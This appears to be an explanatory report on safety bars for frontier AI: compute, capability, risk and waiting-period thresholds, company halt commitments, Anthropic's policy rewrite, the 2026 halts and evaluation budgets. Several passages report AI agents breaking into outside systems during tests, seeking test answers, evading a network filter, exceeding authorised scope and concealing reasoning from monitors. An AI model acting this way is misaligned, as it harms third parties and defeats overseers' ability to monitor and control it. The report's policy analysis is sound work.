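# Proposed safety bars for frontier AI and the critics who have endorsed them

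## What a safety bar is and what it has to specify

A safety bar is a stated condition that a developer must meet before it may train, use or release a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is as capable, or nearly as capable, as any built so far. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both build them. Some bars are promises a company makes about its own conduct. Others are proposed in legislative bills, essays or research groups' plans. A bar may block the release of a model that does too well on a test of dangerous skills, cap the computing power that goes into any one model, or make the developer wait.

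### Where in a model's life a bar can apply

Developers train a model by using computers to repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until its output fits a vast body of text and other data. The long first phase is called pre-training, and later phases shape how the model behaves and what tasks it can carry out. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, measured in FLOP. For scale, *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post on Anthropic's model Mythos, gives a figure of around 10²⁷ FLOP, or a billion billion billion operations. This is a guess based on the company's overall supply of computing power, as the writer found no reliable estimates for recent models.

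Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it. Answering customers requires inference, and so does evaluation, in which testers run the model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, often before public release, which makes the model available to outside customers. In practice these stages overlap, since developers also test partly trained models and keep testing released ones.

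Which of these points a bar covers matters because a bar on training prevents a dangerous model from existing, while a bar on release still lets the developer run it in-house indefinitely. When the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the models doing most to speed up the company's research were unreleased, and the earliest had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A model that only employees use can still be dangerous. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start running without human knowledge, if only on a minimal scale.

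In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has long advocated risk assessments when models are released commercially. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now wants to require companies to assess risks earlier, whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.

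Internal use also lets a model help build the next one. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improving the next AI systems in a repeating loop, and "full" RSI means that the loop runs without human involvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a clever enough machine could redesign itself and soon overtake humans. People now use "RSI" in both senses, which causes some needless disagreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened. Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that RSI was "starting to happen", but he meant the looser sense, AI's growing part in building the next generation.

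### Why bars became a political matter in 2026

Amodei's September essay cites a break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety bar that applied only to public release would not have covered it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis the same day, at OpenAI's request and limited to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping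 their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He adds that less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The other reason is what developers report about who now does their research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, though people still chose which problems to work on. In the same article, the company argued that the world would benefit from having an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models, as Scientific American reported. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School saw "some marketing"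 in this, along with a lot of sincere belief. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, as The Indian Express reported. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index, so the estimate is only partly independent of the company. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some of their own work, and the debate had shifted to what should make a company stop and who should decide.

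### The five parts of a bar

An invented rule illustrates what a safety bar has to specify. Suppose a country prohibits companies from releasing a model to the public if it succeeds in more than 10 of 40 practice break-ins on a sealed network. A state laboratory runs the test. A company may release a model that exceeds this limit only if the laboratory repeats the test with the company's safeguards switched on and counts no more than 2 successes.

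The quantity measured is the number of successful practice break-ins, and the level is 10. The consequence is a deployment hold, which here stops only public release, and the judge is the state laboratory. The release condition, meaning what the company must show before the hold ends, is a repeat test with 2 successes or fewer. The company can't release a model that succeeds at 14 break-ins, but it can if it adds safeguards and the count drops to 1. During the hold, the company may still use the version without safeguards internally.

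Real proposals often leave one of the five vague, and disputes then start over that part. The level is vague in Anthropic's safety policy, for example, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the policy with her colleagues' November report and wrote that the threshold looks as if it "has already been crossed", in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reader with a different idea of "dramatic" could disagree based on the same report. A number would leave less room for disagreement, provided somebody can defend it. Amodei's November essay proposes capability thresholds for a future law and leaves a qualified agency to set the values, according to Diario TI.

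Who judges whether a bar has been met may matter more than where the bar is set, since a lenient judge can pass almost anything. Anthropic assessed itself in the risk report it published in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part on AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey in the report offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR later compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

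Using an outside judge also creates difficulties. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason for secrecy in a debate about slowing down, but the redactions leave everyone else unable to check METR's work. A bar therefore has to specify who the judge is, what the judge may see and what the judge may publish.

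A safety bar has to specify a release condition, because a hold without one either lasts forever or ends whenever the company chooses. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Because that release condition is the company's own satisfaction, outsiders have no way to tell whether the company has met it.

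### What the measured quantity stands in for

Safety bars are meant to limit harm, but nobody can measure harm before it happens, so every bar measures something else instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorted the options into compute, capability and risk in its February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The 2026 proposals add elapsed time.

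Compute means the computing power that goes into training. Rewritten this way, the invented rule might forbid any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute is a stand-in for capability, and through capability for risk: models with more training compute have so far tended to be more capable. It has the great convenience that a regulator can know the figure in advance, before the model exists, and legislators have already written FLOP lines into law. But the link is loose. Better algorithms can yield a dangerous model from less compute, and a large model may have only benign abilities, so the Frontier Model Forum would use compute at best as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The November findings at Anthropic make the link look looser still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration there, The Indian Express reported.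 If that holds for other developers, a fixed FLOP line will let through more capable models every year. (A bar can also count compute in another way, as the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety research, for example. That measures the company's effort and says nothing directly about the model.)

A capability bar, like the invented rule in its original form, is based on what the model can do. Capability stands in for the harm that somebody could do with the model, or that the model could do by itself. The Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common kind in companies' safety frameworks and called them an effective compromise, closer to the danger than compute and easier to measure than risk. But they can miss the context, because the same skill at breaking into networks does different damage depending on who gets access and what defences they meet. The brief,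 citing Meta's framework of the same month, also describes a variant that starts from an intolerable outcome and tests whether the model would uniquely enable someone to bring it about.

The claim that capability is easy to measure has become less plausible since February 2025. Kinniment and her co-authors at METR titled their November survey *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). One cause is that models soon score too high for a test to distinguish them. Anthropic recounts that models went from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years on SWE-bench, which asks them to fix real bugs in real software. Regulators cannot use a test that every new model passes to determine which model is more dangerous. Models can also cheat. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face case were after the solutions to the test they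 were taking, and a score based on stolen answers does not measure the intended skill. The case also showed that testing itself can be hazardous, because OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to see the most they could do.

A risk threshold sets a maximum probability for a specified harm over a specified time. The invented rule would forbid release if the estimated chance of the model causing, say, a thousand deaths within a year exceeded one in a million. Of the four kinds of bar, this is the closest to what people care about and the hardest to apply. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand well how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier AI has neither advantage. Somebody would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for which benefits. The Forum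 speaks for the companies that such thresholds would bind, but its technical objection is strong. Until estimation methods improve, people would mostly argue about the estimate instead of the model, and the choice of judge would matter even more than it does for the other kinds of bar.

Elapsed time is the simplest quantity to measure, once the rule defines when the count starts. A waiting period might bar a developer from using a new model to build more capable ones until a fixed number of days after training ends. But the days are a proxy for work such as testing the model and repairing its safeguards, and they pass whether or not anyone does it. Amodei says he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause for much the same reason. He questioned what anyone would do with the extra time, since the models of that day were too weak to teach much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks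 the models of 2026 are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

A waiting period also helps where RSI is the concern, because it slows the loop even if the company learns nothing from it. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law. The Straits Times reports that he claims only that the shorter wait keeps a new model from starting on the next generation at once.

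## Company promises to halt deployment, and the halts of 2026

Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, the earliest safety bars were promises that companies made about their own conduct. The early bars were conditional, and people in the field call them if-then commitments. If a model shows a named dangerous ability before safeguards against it exist, the company stops deploying or developing the model. The usual example is a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Before going further, the company would need filters that block such requests and computer security strong enough to prevent theft of the model.

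A halt to deployment keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it, but it doesn't help if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief needs to run the model). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives another reason to be ready to stop development. Developers may be able to catch some problems, such as a model that pretends to share its developer's aims, only during training.

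### The 2023 scheme for pausing together

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dealt with its own models, in September 2023. The same month, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, addressed what all the other companies should do once one company finds a dangerous model.

Their scheme has five steps. First, testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities. Second, when a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and publishes no related research. (Restricting access works only for models that run on the developer's own servers, since nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.) Third, the other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work. Fourth,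 during the pause, the first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer, and puts controls on its use. Fifth, the companies resume work once the model has reached a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold for ending a pause higher than the danger threshold that started it. The model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. They give no number for either threshold, and they expect that whoever decides will need some discretion.

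Who that should be depends on which of four versions the companies or governments adopt:

- If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself when to restart, under whatever pressure the public can apply. Those whose own models passed will probably want to restart first.
- Under a contract between developers, they decide together. A company could still break the contract and pay the penalty, and some lawyers might see the arrangement as an illegal agreement among competitors.
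- A single auditor could test every participant's models, tell the others when one fails and give permission to resume.
- A law could require the tests and the pause, with a regulator deciding when it ends on the auditor's advice.

Alaga and Schuett thought the single auditor was the best compromise between what would benefit society and what might actually happen. They preferred any of the other versions to voluntary pausing. They also saw that companies might resist the scheme, since an auditor that can stop a company's research can cost it billions of dollars. Companies might also exploit it if there were several auditors, because a developer that had fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

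In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This agreement in principle leaves open how dangerous a capability must be to warrant a pause.

### What the companies wrote down

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies have both, and only Cohere has neither. The last column of the table below gives each company's overall mark in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a stricter study of the same twelve companies.

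| Company | Halting deployment (METR) | Halting development (METR) | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | No | Yes | 11% |
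| Naver | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | 8% |

METR's count covers only whether a policy has such a clause, and the clauses differ widely. If Amazon's safeguards can't adequately reduce a model's risk, it will not deploy the model until it has found better ones. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if protection against misuse is inadequate and pauses development if security is inadequate. xAI, which makes Grok, will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The second limit is very lenient. METR counts NVIDIA as having a clause on halting development because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but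 NVIDIA doesn't specify when that would be.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", meaning its abilities create a new kind of threat, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

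Stelling and her co-authors, who worked at the research group SaferAI, wanted to know how much such documents commit a company to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions about them. The researchers marked every company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 marks. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher marked the first three groups and another the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

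The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's youth only partly explains the low scores.

One criterion requires a clear policy of putting development on hold when a company can't achieve the necessary safeguards, until it can. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had the highest score, 50%, and each policy had a weakness. OpenAI had no provision for withdrawing a model already on the market. Anthropic had one, as a last resort, but was vaguer about delaying a release. Meta would stop only if a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so it could proceed with a dangerous model if a competitor's was equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down, which does not firmly commit it to doing so, and METR did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development.

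Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to their marks. They graded documents rather than conduct, so a company could score well with a policy it ignores, or badly despite having careful staff. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the criticism of vague wording doesn't depend on the exact marks, and it now matters legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a commitment that begins "we may consider" would be difficult to violate. It remains unclear what counts as a violation.

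### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP scored highest in the study, and Anthropic replaced it soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such requirement.

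Two lists have replaced it. The first lists measures that Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second lists measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but that it does not unconditionally promise to take alone. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model has moved to the second list, as has the duty to make a strong argument for safety once AI can automate AI research.

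The earlier promise was weaker than many people thought because it had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that before the 2026 change Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others had none, and that it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

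Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. One was that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Governments had also not acted as Anthropic had hoped they would when models neared the thresholds.

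The main argument was that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report that the company also argued that when crossing a threshold means very costly safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it.

The argument from ambiguity is persuasive, because models have quickly become too capable for the tests meant to measure them. The argument from competition needs more support than Anthropic gives it. It depends on the assumption that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which the company's investors would also like to be true. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had led to a pause, and the company acknowledges in the July revision of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026),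 that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others continue, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic has replaced the promise mostly with disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. In the July version, one way to cross the threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If Anthropic concluded that it had crossed the threshold, it would have to carry out security projects, keep complete records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and produce a risk report reviewed by at least one outsider, but it would not have to halt.

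In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic no longer has a gate that a model must pass before release. Others felt deceived. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had told him that the policy bound the company in advance. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. The point in that discussion most damaging to company promises in general is that a company that can rewrite its commitment whenever it likes has only announced its current intentions.

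They were answering *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. He grants that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In the comments, defenders of the change added that they had hoped voluntary promises would lead to regulation. With regulation unlikely, they thought it made more sense to concentrate on transparency.

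Williams and Freund began as critics and ended up mildly in favour. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the third to a promise the company wouldn't have honoured. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without offering the extra disclosure. They also suggest a middle option, such as requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain level of ability. That would have restored a check of sorts on deployment with little added burden, and Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause don't explain why it is missing.

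In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added a sentence to the policy confirming that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and within months it had paused.

### The halts of August and September

OpenAI's first halt came on 7 August 2026. According to Reuters, the company announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August, Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account, says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

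On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

The widest halt came in late September. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, attributes it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Both may have contributed. A few days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

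| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work, 7 August | Possible Critical ability in cyberattacks | Internal Astra work that fell short of strengthened controls | No end date reported; Astra's release began on 3 September | Meeting the strengthened controls |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Followed the Hugging Face break-in | Training of its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | None reported |
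| Anthropic: tests and training environments, described 31 August | Followed break-ins at three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | None reported |
| OpenAI: general pause, announced by 25 September | Agent evaded a network filter (or, in the AP's account, agents probed government sites) | All other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models | Open-ended | OpenAI's confidence that it has additional safeguards |
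| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | None reported |

Only the August hold on Astra resembles the promise in a company's framework. OpenAI had named the ability and the level in advance, and it acted on a suspicion, before it had established that Astra had reached that level. That is a point in favour of if-then commitments, but they still leave much to the company's judgement. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, restricting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This is compatible with the Preparedness Framework if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI itself decided that they were.

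The other halts followed something a model had done, whereas OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks and in improving AI. A model could leave its test environment or exceed its instructions without reaching Critical in any of these areas, so the frameworks were a poor guide to what would make companies stop in 2026. A bar based on that year's events would probably include incidents as triggers. For example, if an agent escaped its test environment, all similar work would stop until somebody had established how it got out.

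OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work that mattered to them, which is evidence against the most cynical view of the companies. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever really pause, and many people would have guessed the same of OpenAI. Anthropic stopped under a policy that no longer required it to, and later postponed the pre-training of its next model to January 2027. Still, most of the completed halts lasted weeks and concerned training or tests. Customers lost models they already had in only one case, after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company couldn't check nationalities reliably, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

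The halts of 2026 lacked two steps in the 2023 scheme: a coordinated pause and a safety threshold that outsiders could check. When OpenAI stopped, its competitors had no obligation to stop similar work. Meta did delay a release of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as Mark Zuckerberg mentioned in September, but it made that decision independently and only for its own model. The closest equivalent to a checkable threshold was the strengthened controls for Astra, a standard OpenAI had set for itself.

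This makes it hard to tell whether the September pause is over. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date, and news reports up to 7 October mention no resumption. The scope of the pause is also uncertain. The press mostly described a pause in training, while OpenAI's own wording also covered evaluation and any inference in which the model uses tools, which would include much of its internal deployment. Outsiders who don't know exactly what stopped will have trouble noticing when it restarts. TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* argues that the senator's call for a pause may be too vague to enforce without measurable thresholds, independent oversight and rules for restarting, and the companies' own pauses have the same defect.

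### Senator Van Hollen's demand

GPT-6 Astra itself stayed on the market. In September Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, demanded that OpenAI withdraw it unless the company could monitor the model and guarantee that it was safe. OpenAI does not appear to have answered him publicly.

The part about monitoring refers to a weakness that OpenAI had disclosed. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, known as a chain of thought, and developers read it, usually with the help of other models, to catch bad intentions early. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to OpenAI of 9 September that the company had called Astra "less monitorable" at its launch. The model had also shown signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. The office added that safety researchers, including some whom OpenAI had relied on to investigate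 the Hugging Face case, had raised concerns about technical changes to Astra's chain of thought.

No developer can guarantee that a model is safe, so making that part of the demand a rule would amount to a ban. The part about monitoring is worth developing into a safety bar, because testers can measure how well monitoring works. They can have a model attempt forbidden actions in a controlled setting and count how often the people or programs reading its reasoning notice. A regulator could then set a minimum detection rate and order a deployment hold on any model that falls below it.

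Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on measures meant to keep a model from acting against its developer's wishes. Nine scored 10% or less, the weakest result in the category of treating risks. Google DeepMind's framework came closest to Van Hollen's idea, as it addressed whether a model could reason its way around human control without anyone being able to monitor it. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, but its framework had no clause on withdrawing a model after release, so the senator was asking for a step the company had never promised to take. The European Commission has had the power to order a withdrawal in the European Union since 2 August, according to The Next Web (2026).

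## Proposals to scale evaluation compute with the model

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the test used to check it, and test results depend partly on evaluation compute, the computing power used for testing. With too little, a dangerous model can appear harmless and pass. Some developers and researchers have therefore suggested that evaluation compute should scale with the model.

### Why a bigger budget changes the result

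Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses tokens to reason, to call tools such as a code interpreter, and to read the results. Testers usually cap the tokens for each attempt, and a model that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was close to solving it.

Testers can use more compute on one long attempt, in which the model has time to notice a mistake and try something else, or on many separate attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in 1% of the time and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 5 attempts and 95% for 300. Testers who stop at 5 would probably report that the model can't do it, even though a criminal gang able to run 300 would probably get in.

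Test results also depend on how testers prompt the model. In an October 2024 review of the first year of its scaling policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it produce several answers and keep the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models as a result.

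### The measured effect

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026) measures how much the compute budget matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran six models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

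Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. When an attempt exceeded the model's context window, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published tests typically allow and the study's much larger budget.

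| Benchmark | Content | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
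| HealthBench (Hard) | Clinical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely, with a spread of 10 or 11 points around the average. The two software benchmarks look flat partly because published tests already allow millions of tokens. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench does seem insensitive to a larger token budget, at least in this set-up, since all six models levelled off within the usual one.

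The results on cyberattacks matter most for safety bars. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier data on ten models' attempts at 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. According to AISI, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

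AISI also estimated time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A hypothetical bar that blocked models with horizons above 8 hours would therefore allow such a model if it were tested with 2.5 million tokens but block it if it were tested with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A test that keeps its old budget will therefore underestimate each generation of models by more than the last.

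Most of the study's limits suggest that it understates the effect. It used one simple, general-purpose set-up, and a determined attacker could build a better one. But telling a model whether its answer is correct is realistic only where an attacker could also check, as with a break-in. FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks, and all the models predate GPT-6 Astra.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets, state how many attempts and how much feedback the model had, and compare model generations at the same budgets. Their advice applies to any bar based on capability, though they don't propose one themselves. For example, a rule that blocks any model that succeeds in more than 10 of 40 practice break-ins is incomplete until it specifies how many tokens and attempts the model gets for each break-in.

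### Testing again whenever training compute grows

The oldest rule linking tests to compute sets how often a developer tests. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved, so a better algorithm counts as more compute.

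Anthropic paired this interval with a safety buffer. It aimed for its warning tests to trigger when a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the level it was worried about. A model that narrowly missed the warning at one test could grow at most fourfold in effective compute before the next. It would then be past the warning but still below the dangerous level, and training would pause unless the necessary safeguards were ready.

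In October 2024 Anthropic kept the factor of four and lengthened the time limit to six months. It had missed the three-month deadline once, by three days, and said the short interval made teams prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It dropped the sixfold buffer because evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has similarly said that nobody yet understands how improvements after training will affect performance. Since the 2026 rewrite, the timetable has depended on the calendar and the company's judgement. Besides its regular risk reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

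The fourfold trigger could miss large gains in capability, a weakness that became clearer later. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an equivalent measure, perplexity, as a shared measure for the industry, and published OpenAI's own figures. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity misses. A developer relying on it alone might hardly have retested during those years, so the time limit was the more important half of Anthropic's rule.

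Other developers made weaker commitments. Stelling and colleagues graded companies on whether they tie evaluation frequency to effective compute or to fixed periods, and gave 0% to one framework that offered only to "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training". *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, lists planned increases in model size as a factor in when to test, along with the type of risk and whether the developer can reverse a deployment.

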